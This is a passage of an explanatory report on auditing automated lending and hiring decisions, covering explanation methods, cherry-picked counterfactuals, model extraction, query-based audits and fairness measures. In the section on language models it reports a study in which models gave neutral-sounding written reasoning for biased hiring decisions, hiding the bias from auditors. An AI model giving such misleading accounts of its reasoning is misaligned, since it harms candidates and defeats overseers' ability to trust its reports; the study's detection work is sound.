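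More letters would help the auditor, but the lender could change what they show by choosing whom to compare each applicant with. The applicant from the first example, whose postcode index was 0.6, loses 1.2 points for it compared with the average applicant, so her letter would list the postcode first. If the lender compared minority applicants only with one another, she would lose just 0.2 points, because their postcode index averages 0.5. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this effect with SHAP on an invented dataset containing two groups. Switching the reference data for one person from her own group to the whole population moved nearly all the credit from one input to another.

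Explanations are therefore better evidence that a model uses a factor than that it doesn't. If an honest letter lists the postcode as a reason for the decision, the auditor knows that the model uses postcodes and can look into it. The auditor learns much less from a hundred honest letters that don't mention the postcode, because the lender may have chosen a reference point or a counterfactual that leaves it out.

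### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that expects a refused customer to challenge its decision would rather give her an explanation she can't contest. The bank also normally chooses the method used to produce the explanation. Bordt and colleagues add that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so a judge or auditor has nothing to check the bank's choice against.

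Their experiments suggest the bank has a lot of freedom in which explanation it gives. On a standard dataset of German credit records with 20 inputs, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. On a diabetes dataset, they trained a linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explanations of the same prediction could be quite different depending on which model had made it. In a similar comparison on the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. A bank can therefore change its explanations by choosing another model that is about as accurate, and an auditor would struggle to argue that the choice was improper.

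A dishonest developer can also manipulate explanations deliberately. SHAP and LIME feed a model altered cases, many of which look unlike any real person. The developer can build a model that discriminates among real applicants but not among these artificial cases, and the explanations will then fail to reveal the discrimination. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner might catch this by reading the code, but would find it much harder to fault ordinary choices of model and settings.

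Finally, they argue that an auditor can't tell whether an explanation matches the model without querying the model. But an auditor who can query the model can test it for discrimination directly, so they advise her to ignore the explanations. Explanations may still reduce the number of queries she needs.

The experiments show that banks have this freedom, but not that they abuse it. Bordt and colleagues also expect much of their criticism not to apply to interpretable models, though they know of no research that tests such models when the parties have opposing interests. The lender's case suggests that interpretability alone is not enough, because the lender can choose a convenient reference point even with a very simple formula. The applicant is protected from that only if the lender also discloses the formula, which lets anyone work out every possible explanation.

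Popoola and Sheppard go further and claim that post-hoc methods, because of their structure, cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. But they also give auditors a reason to care about explanations. They imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group and are both approved, though the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. An auditor who compared only approvals would miss this difference.

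### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an auditor could catch a company that chooses its counterfactuals selectively. It calls a counterfactual cherry-picked if another available one ranks higher under the rule the provider is supposed to follow. In the opening example, a lender tells a rejected woman that she would have been approved with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. The lender had also found that she would have been approved if she were a man. Because it claimed to prefer explanations that change the fewest inputs, it should have given her the one about gender, which changes only one input.

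But a provider can look at all the candidate explanations, choose one, and only then announce a rule that favours it. In another invented case, a 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job. In the counterfactual with the fewest changes, she earns €28,000 and is a man. The lender would rather tell her that she needed to earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be a year older, which changes three inputs instead of two. If the lender measures distance on rescaled inputs instead of counting changes, this explanation is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both measures are standard, so an auditor could not easily object to either.

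The detection test used a well-known census dataset and a provider that secretly avoided counterfactuals involving sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the full code and could rerun it. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, ten cases were enough to expose it. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, none of the first ten cases exposed it, but 8 of the first 100 did.

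Cherry-picking was much harder to detect when the auditor did not know the random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices. Ordinary variation between runs was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive inputs changed fewer inputs on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better by a common measure of quality.

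An auditor who has only the letters is in the weakest position. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detecting cherry-picking from explanations alone is infeasible under almost all realistic conditions. They describe one exception, in which the company has committed to a simple type of model and the letters imply a pattern that no such model could produce. For example, no weighted sum can approve men only when their incomes are low and women only when their incomes are high.

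The experiments mostly used one dataset, one type of model and one family of counterfactual methods, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real lender. The proposed remedy, that regulators and industries settle the method, the ranking rule and the seeds in advance, still seems sensible. An auditor could then check whether a company followed the agreed procedure. If the company writes its own procedure, a successful rerun shows only that the procedure could have produced the explanation, and the company may have tried and discarded many others.

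### What explanations do for the person refused

Explanations can still help the people who receive them. Górski lists three uses: understanding a decision, contesting it, and finding out what to change before applying again. Suppose the applicant in the table has repaid a loan that is still on her file, so her debt value should be −0.5 instead of 1. Either explanation lists debt as a reason, which prompts her to check it. With the correct figure, she would score 0.5 and get the loan.

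Bordt and colleagues object that explanations serve these purposes only if they are true, and that an opponent has little incentive to tell the truth. This is less of a worry when applicants can check an explanation themselves, because they know their own income and debts and can reapply to see whether the promised change gets them approved. The customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case could see that her disclosed score was inconsistent with the refusal.

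Górski is sceptical for a different reason. He argues that technical explanations often give consumers either too little information or formulas they can't connect to their own situation, and that lenders should also have to justify their decisions legally. This would arguably help auditors too, because a lender that had to defend its use of postcodes would have to disclose that it used them.

However, an explanation that helps an applicant may not help an auditor. The woman in Hinns and colleagues' opening example got a raise, reapplied two years later and was accepted. The explanation helped her get accepted, but it didn't show that the decision had depended on her gender.

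### Whether people notice unfairness

Supporters of explanations often hope that human reviewers will use them to spot and correct biased advice. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this with 600 people recruited online. Each person read 14 short biographies, each with a recommendation from an AI model, and decided whether the subject was a professor or a teacher. Six of the recommendations were wrong, and all six followed a gender stereotype. The model mistook three women professors for teachers and three men teachers for professors.

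One group saw no explanations. The other two saw the same recommendations with different words highlighted, because the researchers had trained one model on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and another on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "dance".

People who saw job-related words rated the AI's fairness at 3.53 out of 5, while people who saw gendered words rated it at 2.54. The recommendations were identical, so the models were equally biased in the cases people saw. This is probably the most important result for an auditor, because an innocent-looking explanation can make a system seem fair even when its errors fall along gender lines.

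The explanations did not make people more accurate. People were right 59.5% of the time without explanations, 56.9% when the explanations highlighted job-related words and 58.0% when they highlighted gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the University of Texas, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender. But they overruled correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

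The explanations did change who bore the errors. Without them, people mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did men. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, while highlighting job-related words widened it. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that the gap narrowed because people shifted errors from one group to the other, not because they got better at recognising bad advice.

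Proxies make the task harder. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Navita Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 350 people predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each batch of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. Some participants saw the applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university instead, which acted as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanations were bar charts showing how much each input contributed to the prediction. For numerical inputs, the contribution was the input's weight multiplied by its value.

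When the model used gender directly, explanations lowered its fairness rating by 0.89 points. When it used the university, explanations raised the rating by 0.11 points, which was not significant. People who saw explanations accepted fewer women in both cases, by 13 percentage points when the model used gender and by 7 when it used the university. Some people adopted the model's reasoning, and one wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

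The researchers then told participants that the model had favoured men, and told some of them which universities were associated with women. Among people who already had explanations for the university model, those who got both facts lowered their fairness ratings by 0.66 points and accepted 10 percentage points more women. Both facts are about groups, and neither appears in an explanation of one decision. Even so, the decisions of people who received both explanations and disclosures were no fairer than those of people who received neither.

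The participants were online volunteers, not auditors, and did not know at first that the study was about fairness. A trained auditor looking for proxies would probably do better. But looking for proxies may not be enough, since one participant who had learned that the model was biased correctly suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college and still did not know how to identify discrimination from the charts.

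Other kinds of explanation may work better than lists of inputs. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied mistaken AI advice in general, not bias. It found that lists of inputs led people to follow the AI even when it was wrong, while explanations based on similar examples helped them keep their accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations built around a chosen fairness criterion in simulated parole decisions. These explanations slightly improved people's decisions but did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The choice of criterion also seemed to influence their decisions, so whoever designs such an explanation gains some power over the outcome.

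### Reasons written by language models

A language model can produce an explanation in ordinary prose. For example, an employer might give it a CV and ask it to reason briefly before recommending whether to interview the candidate. The model generates this reasoning, often called a chain of thought, in the same way as any other text, and it may omit factors that affected the answer, even though it can look more informative than a bar chart.

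In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models for racial and gender bias in hiring. They took real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked commercial and open models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias, which worked well in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, consistently favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

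Karvonen and Marks report that, in their written reasoning, the models consistently gave neutral-sounding justifications for demonstrably biased decisions. An employer could hand all of this text to an auditor, who could read every page without finding the bias.

Removing names did not prevent the bias either. The researchers took anonymous CVs and added membership of the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Models again became biased, and their reasoning still did not show it. A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige, so the researchers looked inside the open models for evidence that race was involved. Using a separate set of invented cases, they identified a pattern in the internal activations that corresponded to race, and neutralised it while the models read the CVs. This significantly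 reduced the effect of the college, which suggests that the models were inferring race.

Across the tests, neutralising the patterns for race and gender cut the measured bias to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. An outsider would need white-box access to do this to a commercial model. But Karvonen and Marks found the bias without using such access, by submitting CVs that differed only in the details that signalled race or gender and comparing the decisions. Any auditor with black-box access could do the same. The study covers hiring, not lending, and its models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

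## Testing a model through its explanations

An auditor learns little from a lender's decision letters that don't mention the postcode, because the lender chose how to explain each decision. She can learn more if she picks the cases herself and the lender agrees in advance how it will explain them. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2024) calculates how many queries such an auditor needs, with and without explanations.

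### The audit as a series of queries

In this setup, the company keeps its model secret but answers queries. The auditor knows what type of model it is, for instance a weighted sum. She submits a case, and the company returns the model's decision and an explanation. She then either submits another case or stops and gives a verdict of yes or no. The query complexity is the number of queries she makes before stopping.

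The auditor must decide whether the model is sensitive to a chosen feature, meaning that changing that input alone can change the decision. If two applicants have the same income and debt but different postcode indexes, and the lender approves only one, Yadav and colleagues call them a responsive pair. The lender's model is sensitive to postcodes if at least one responsive pair exists, and the share of all possible pairs that are responsive measures how sensitive it is. The auditor must always answer "no" if that share is zero, and must answer "yes" with high probability if it exceeds a threshold she set beforehand. For shares between zero and the threshold, no finite number of queries guarantees the right answer.

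The auditor can do all this with invented applicants, without knowing anyone's race. But finding that postcodes affect the lender's decisions doesn't show how many more minority applicants the lender refuses as a result.

### Random pairs

The simplest test uses no explanations. The auditor submits random pairs of inputs that differ only in the postcode until the two inputs in a pair get different decisions. If this happens for 1% of pairs, her chance of finding at least one such pair among n is 1 − 0.99^n, which reaches 95% at 299 pairs, or 598 queries. If it happens for only 0.1%, she needs nearly 3,000 pairs for the same chance.

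She would need far fewer pairs for the invented lender. If she drew postcodes at random from its applicants, about 31% of pairs would be responsive, so ten pairs would almost certainly be enough. The 1% figure would fit a lender whose formula weighted the postcode index at about −0.05 instead of −2. Explanations therefore save the most queries when an input seldom changes a decision, which is also when that input does the least harm on average.

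Testing random pairs can't prove that an input never matters. An auditor who sees no reaction in 299 pairs can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 1% of pairs are responsive.

### One query with a counterfactual

For a weighted sum, Yadav and colleagues prove that one query is enough if the company returns the nearest counterfactual, measured in a straight line. The boundary between approval and refusal is then a flat surface. The shortest route to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, and for a weighted sum the weights give that direction. For the lender, whose boundary is at a score of zero, the formula is

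change in each input = −(score ÷ sum of squared weights) × weight of that input

The applicant with high debt from the previous section, at (0, 1, 0), scores −1. The squared weights add up to 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, so each input changes by a ninth of its weight. Her nearest counterfactual is about (0.22, 0.89, −0.22), or strictly just beyond that point, since the lender approves only scores above zero. The postcode index changed, so the auditor knows that it affects the score, because an input with zero weight would have stayed the same. If the index had not changed, that would be evidence that the model doesn't use it, whereas the postcode's absence from an ordinary letter is not.

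The result depends on how the lender measures distance. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows that one answer may not be enough if the lender minimises the sum of the changes instead. On that measure, raising the applicant's income by 0.5 is as good as lowering her postcode index by 0.5, so the lender can return the income change and leave out the postcode. If income weighed slightly more than the postcode, the nearest counterfactual would change only income for every applicant. An auditor who only checked whether the postcode changed would then wrongly clear the lender.

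She could still get the right answer with a few more queries. Every exact counterfactual lies on the boundary, and enough of these points determine where the boundary is. Otto and colleagues prove that a model with p inputs takes p + 1 well-chosen queries, so the lender's model would take four.

### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor explanation describes a range of cases around the applicant's in which all, or nearly all, get the same decision. The lender might state that it refuses everyone with income below 0.2, debt above 0.8 and a postcode index above −0.1. This is true because even the highest-scoring person in this range scores below zero. The auditor then knows the outcome of many cases she never submitted.

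But an anchor can be true without helping the auditor. Suppose a lender considers only debt and refuses anyone whose debt is 0 or more. If it refuses an applicant whose debt is 1 and explains that it refuses everyone with a debt of 1 or more, the explanation doesn't help the auditor find the limit. Yadav and colleagues show that, in the worst case, an auditor needs about as many queries with anchors as without explanations. Their auditor keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far and chooses queries that narrow these down quickly. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs and with the logarithm of the precision she wants.

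Typical anchors did better in their experiments. The researchers drew up to 30 extra cases from a box of fixed size around each query and gave them the same decision as the query. On a census dataset, the auditor then needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the weights at least as accurately. These boxes were honest and reasonably informative, but a company that wanted to slow an audit could supply less informative ones without lying.

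A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple tests, such as whether debt is above 0.5. The natural explanation is the path, the list of tests the case went through. If the path includes the postcode, the auditor stops. If not, she changes a value on the path to send the next case down another branch. In the worst case she must explore the whole tree, so the number of queries grows in proportion to its size.

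In practice she usually finds the input much sooner. The table gives the average number of queries over 1,000 runs on the deepest trees that Yadav and colleagues tested.

| Dataset | Input under test | Nodes in the tree | Nodes that test the input | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Gender | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |
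| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees used the input in question. To clear a company whose tree didn't use it, the auditor would have to follow every path, and the census tree has nearly 600. An input can also appear in a path without affecting the decision, if both branches of its test lead to the same result, so she should confirm a "yes" with an actual pair.

The comparison counts only the auditor's queries, because the company computes the explanations. An auditor who had to compute the explanations herself would lose the advantage with some common methods. By default, SHAP sends a model about 500 extra queries to explain one output, and LIME sends 5,000. The random-pair test above needs 598 in total.

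### What an answer gives away

The answer that shows the lender uses postcodes also reveals its formula. The three changes, 0.22, −0.11 and −0.22, are proportional to the weights, 2, −1 and −2. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so Otto and colleagues can also recover the threshold. A competitor could then predict every decision the lender makes, and an applicant could work out which small misstatements would get her approved.

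This is the company's objection to giving such answers, and it applies to individual applicants as well as auditors. Even an explanation of how different data would have changed the result, which the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, can reveal a formula. Suppose the lender wrote to the applicant at (0, 1, 0) that any one of three changes would have been enough: 0.5 more income, 1 less debt or 0.5 less on the postcode index. The weights are inversely proportional to these amounts, so anyone who knew that the model was a weighted sum could reconstruct the formula from her letter.

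*Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) shows that a small number of counterfactuals can be enough to build a faithful copy of a model. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) reports that some researchers had doubted that counterfactuals leak much, arguing that an explanation of one case conveys little of a model's internal logic. Wang and colleagues copied neural networks more efficiently by requesting a counterfactual and then a counterfactual of that counterfactual. This gave them two points to train the copy on, close to the decision boundary and on opposite sides of it.

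In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) went further and perfectly reconstructed decision trees and combinations of trees. Their method requires the company to return the nearest counterfactual within any region the questioner names. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely offer this.

Other explanations may leak less. Magara and colleagues tested whether SHAP and LIME, with default settings, help an outsider copy a model that works on tables of data. Across six datasets and five types of model, knowing which inputs ranked highest gave no systematic advantage. LIME also returns the cut-off values it uses to group each input, and these improved the copies by up to 41 percentage points. The cut-offs come from the background data rather than the model, and an attacker with similar data could calculate useful substitutes.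 The researchers caution that their results don't show that explanations are generally harmless. They also tested only the ranking of inputs, not how much each one contributed. If the lender discloses that a postcode index of 0.6 lowered an applicant's score by 1.2 points compared with the average of 0, it has also disclosed that the index's weight is −2.

A company that answers queries already runs some risk of having its model copied, even if it doesn't explain its decisions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites work from 2016 showing that outsiders could copy simple models from many commercial services by using information in their ordinary answers, such as confidence values. Refusing to explain decisions therefore slows copying but doesn't prevent it.

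Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient auditor has to extract part of the hidden model. They also prove that any procedure that can learn a model exactly can audit it with the same number of queries. An honest auditor and a thief may therefore send identical queries, and the company can tell them apart only by who they are and what they have promised to do with the answers. The risk of theft is a good reason to restrict who receives exact counterfactuals, but a weak one for withholding them from an auditor bound to secrecy.

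### When the assumptions fail

The one-query result requires truthful answers, a model of a known and simple type, and an exact explanation. A company that answered from a different model could pass easily. An honest company could also pass by accident if the auditor assumed the wrong type of model. Suppose the lender ignored postcodes except for applicants with debt above 1.5. The nearest counterfactual for the applicant at (0, 1, 0) would then be (0.4, 0.8, 0). An auditor who assumed the model was a weighted sum would conclude that postcodes never matter.

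Rounding can also hide the evidence. If the postcode index had a weight of −0.05 throughout, the counterfactual would change the index by only 0.01, which would not show in a letter with figures rounded to one decimal place.

Large language models fall far short of these conditions when they explain their own predictions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four inputs, then name a change that would reverse each prediction. The researchers had collected each model's predictions for every possible combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each one.

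The changes the models proposed usually reversed the prediction but were much larger than necessary. To raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with every feature at its maximum. An auditor can't tell from such an answer which features affect the prediction. When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly proposed changes too small to reverse the prediction. On every dataset, each model found the smallest sufficient change in at most 32% of cases. Newer models may do better, but the study found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task.

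Even when a separate program computes the explanations, an outsider may be unable to check them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider auditors or groups of users who pool decisions and explanations for a random sample of cases. Many explanations describe the model only in a small region around one case, so an auditor needs other cases in that region to check them. When the model has many inputs, the sample may contain almost none. If an explanation holds only within a fifth of the range of each of 20 inputs, and cases are spread evenly and independently, about one case in 95 trillion falls inside the region. The researchers conclude that the auditor needs more access to the model. Unlike the auditors in their analysis, one who can choose her own cases can place queries inside the region, but she would have to do so again for each explanation.

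For a large neural network, the auditor must therefore rely mostly on random pairs. That test doesn't depend on the type of model or require explanations. Karvonen and Marks used the same basic approach in their hiring tests.

### Explaining a system from its records

An auditor who can't submit queries may still have records of past cases and decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to explain a system from such records alone. The method estimates how much knowing an input helps to predict the decision, rather than how the decision would change if the input changed.

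The method gives each value of each input a score and adds the scores to predict the system's decision. During fitting, it repeatedly hides a random selection of inputs so that the scores give a reasonable prediction from the remaining inputs. The input whose score shifts the prediction most counts as the most important for that case.

Rawal and colleagues tested their method on product listings that The Markup, a news organisation, had collected from Amazon to investigate its recommendations. The Markup could not query Amazon's system, so it had trained a model to mimic the rankings and used SHAP to explain the mimic. Rawal and colleagues trained several other mimics that were about as accurate and found that SHAP ranked the inputs differently for each, so Amazon could have blamed any awkward finding on the choice of mimic. Their own method needed no mimic. Like The Markup's analysis, it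 showed that being an Amazon brand was the most important factor, but it also identified whether Amazon itself sold the product as important.

The method also worked well on models built to hide discrimination from SHAP and LIME, because it uses only real cases. In ten experiments, it ranked the hidden sensitive input first at least 89% of the time. SHAP and LIME ranked it first more than 5% of the time in only one experiment.

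Rawal and colleagues think the method could help enforce the EU AI Act. The Act gives market surveillance authorities access to datasets but, as they read it, does not normally let those authorities submit new cases. The method can also test whether facts the system never received, such as an applicant's race, help predict its decisions.

But an input can predict a decision without influencing it. Suppose the lender removed postcodes from its formula, and people in minority areas had lower incomes. The postcode would still help predict refusals, so Rule of Thumb could rank it as important, even though two applicants who differed only in postcode would always get the same decision. The auditor would have found a disparity worth investigating, but not its cause. Gaps in the records make this problem worse. The public American mortgage data leave out credit scores, so any recorded input that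 tends to vary with those scores would help predict refusals even if it had no influence on them.

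## Measuring discrimination from a system's decisions

An auditor can measure discrimination between groups without knowing how a model works. She needs to know what the system decided about each person and which group each person belongs to. A typical bias audit has six steps:

1. Choose the decision to study and the groups to compare.
2. Find out or estimate each person's group.
3. Pick a measure of the difference between groups.
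4. Collect real decisions, or send the system matched test cases.
5. Calculate how much of the result could be chance.
6. Look for the cause.

An auditor first chooses which decision to measure and which groups to compare, and these choices can determine the result. An employer's software may score candidates before a recruiter chooses whom to interview and a manager chooses whom to hire, and a gap between groups at one stage may shrink or grow at the next. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, in which leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. An auditor who compared only Black with white applicants would not have learned that the disadvantage fell on the men.

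### Finding out who belongs to which group

Many organisations don't record race, and some aren't allowed to ask about it, so auditors often guess it from surnames and addresses. The hypothetical lender approves 36% of one group and 64% of the other. Suppose a fifth of the people an auditor places in each group belong in the other, and her mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. She will find approval rates of about 42% and 58%, a gap of 17 percentage points instead of 28.

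Mistakes in guessing race can have the opposite effect when they are related to the decision. If she counted everyone with an above-average postcode index as a minority applicant, she would be wrong about 28% of them but still measure a gap of about 47 points, because the lender's formula penalises the same index she used to guess race. An audit report should therefore explain how the auditor assigned people to groups, especially when the model may use similar information.

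Official demographic data may become scarcer in the United States. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their employees' race and sex to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In July 2026 the agency voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, as Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*. Selection rates can't be calculated from these reports because they count employees, not applicants, but the agency has used them to decide which employers to investigate.

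### Measures that disagree

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group, and the demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. Error-rate gaps are differences between groups in the false negative rate, which is the share of qualified people whom the system rejects, or the false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified people whom it selects. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* gives the usual names for two standards based on these rates: "equalized odds" requires both to be equal across groups, while "equal opportunity" requires only that qualified people have the same chance of selection across groups.

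Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a licence, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women have one. The employer tries two screening tools.

| | Tool A: men | Tool A: women | Tool B: men | Tool B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed applicants selected | 50 of 50 | 40 of 40 | 45 of 50 | 30 of 40 |
| Unlicensed applicants selected | 0 of 50 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 50 | 15 of 60 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 40% | 45% | 45% |
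| False negative rate | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

Tool A makes no mistakes, yet it has an impact ratio of 0.8 and a parity gap of 10 points. Tool B has an impact ratio of 1 and no parity gap, but it rejects a quarter of the licensed women and only a tenth of the licensed men. If the groups differ in the share who are qualified, no tool can equalise the selection rates and both error rates unless it selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless.

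Even the two measures based on selection rates can disagree. If an employer selects 4% of men and 2% of women, the impact ratio is 0.5 and the gap is 2 percentage points. If it selects 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio is better, at 0.83, but the gap is wider, at 15 points, and women are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. An auditor who picks the measure after seeing the results can often find one that supports the conclusion she wants, so she should choose the measure beforehand.

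Error rates also require more data than an impact ratio, which an auditor can calculate from decisions and group membership alone. To calculate error rates, the auditor must also know who was actually qualified. An auditor can easily check whether an applicant holds a licence, but not whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, because the lender never gave her a loan.

### The four-fifths rule and chance

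The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference in selection rates can still be adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not be if it is based on a small number of people.

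Chance matters more than many readers of a single ratio would expect. If an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is exactly 0.8. The usual way to find the margin of error works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√[(1 − 0.5) ÷ 50 + (1 − 0.4) ÷ 40] = √0.025 ≈ 0.158

Each fraction is the share of a group that was not selected, divided by the number selected. To get a 95% interval, the auditor divides and multiplies 0.8 by e^(1.96 × 0.158), or about 1.36. The interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the data fit both severe discrimination against women and a slight preference for them. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same selection rates, it narrows to about 0.73 to 0.88. The auditor can then rule out equal treatment on average, but she still can't tell whether the true ratio is above or below 0.8. If the observed ratio were 0.75, she would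 need about 2,500 applicants in each group to show that the true ratio was below 0.8.

The interval is calculated as if the applicants were a sample of everyone the system might judge. If the auditor has every decision from last year, 0.8 is last year's actual ratio, and the interval is about whether the system would produce a similar ratio again.

With small samples, the result of an audit can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and the party that wants to overturn it has to prove its case. With 200 applicants, the interval for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's starts at 0.59 and includes 1, so an auditor who has to prove that women's rate is lower will fail, and so will an employer that has to prove that the ratio is at least 0.8. A law that requires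 an audit without assigning the burden of proof leaves such cases unresolved.

A disclosure law should require counts as well as ratios. A ratio of 0.8 can come from 200 applicants or 2,000, but anyone who has the number of applicants and the number selected in each group can calculate the confidence interval. The law should also require the number of people whose group is unknown, since a ratio based on the third of applicants who answered a survey may not hold for the rest. New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare attempt at this kind of disclosure.

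An auditor who tests a system with invented applicants instead of using real decisions must also know who actually applies. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, define unfairness across several groups as the largest difference in average output between any two of them. They point out that this difference depends on the population as well as the model, because differences in how the model treats rare cases barely affect the average. In a less segregated city, where the postcode index averaged 0.1 for minority applicants and −0.1 for the others, the invented lender's formula would produce a gap of about 5 points instead of 28.

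### Looking for the cause

Overall selection rates can differ between groups even when each decision process treats the groups alike. Suppose the employer that selected 50 men and 40 women was filling two jobs, and each applicant applied for one. It selected 60% of applicants of either sex for the first job and 10% for the second. If 80 of the men and 60 of the women applied for the first job, it would select 48 + 2 = 50 men and 36 + 4 = 40 women. The impact ratio would be 0.8 overall but 1 within each job.

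An auditor should therefore compare people who are alike in relevant ways, if the records allow it. But she has to decide what is relevant, and a poor choice can hide discrimination. If the employer showed its advertisement for the first job mainly to men, adjusting for the job would remove the effect she was looking for.

The same danger arises when the auditor compares people who had the same outcome, because the recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a clear example, an American health-care algorithm.

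### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients with complex needs for a programme that provided extra care, such as dedicated nurses. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and their doctors considered whether to enrol those above the 55th. The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital, along with their insurance claims and medical records. The hospital had asked patients about their race, so the researchers did not need to guess it.

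The scores alone would have misled an auditor. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so they qualified at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was about 0.63, which would have suggested discrimination against them under the four-fifths rule.

The algorithm would have looked fair to an auditor who compared its scores with patients' medical costs. Black and white patients with the same score later had roughly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups, and it did not use race.

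According to their medical records, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients were sicker at the same score because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict costs rather than illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year, probably in part because they had more trouble getting it. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed, even though it predicted costs accurately.

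Obermeyer and colleagues estimated how much difference this made. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. The 46.5% figure is therefore not the result of changing what the algorithm predicts, though it is sometimes taken that way. When the researchers trained new models, switching the target from cost to chronic illness nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. That increase is probably a better guide to what a practical correction would achieve.

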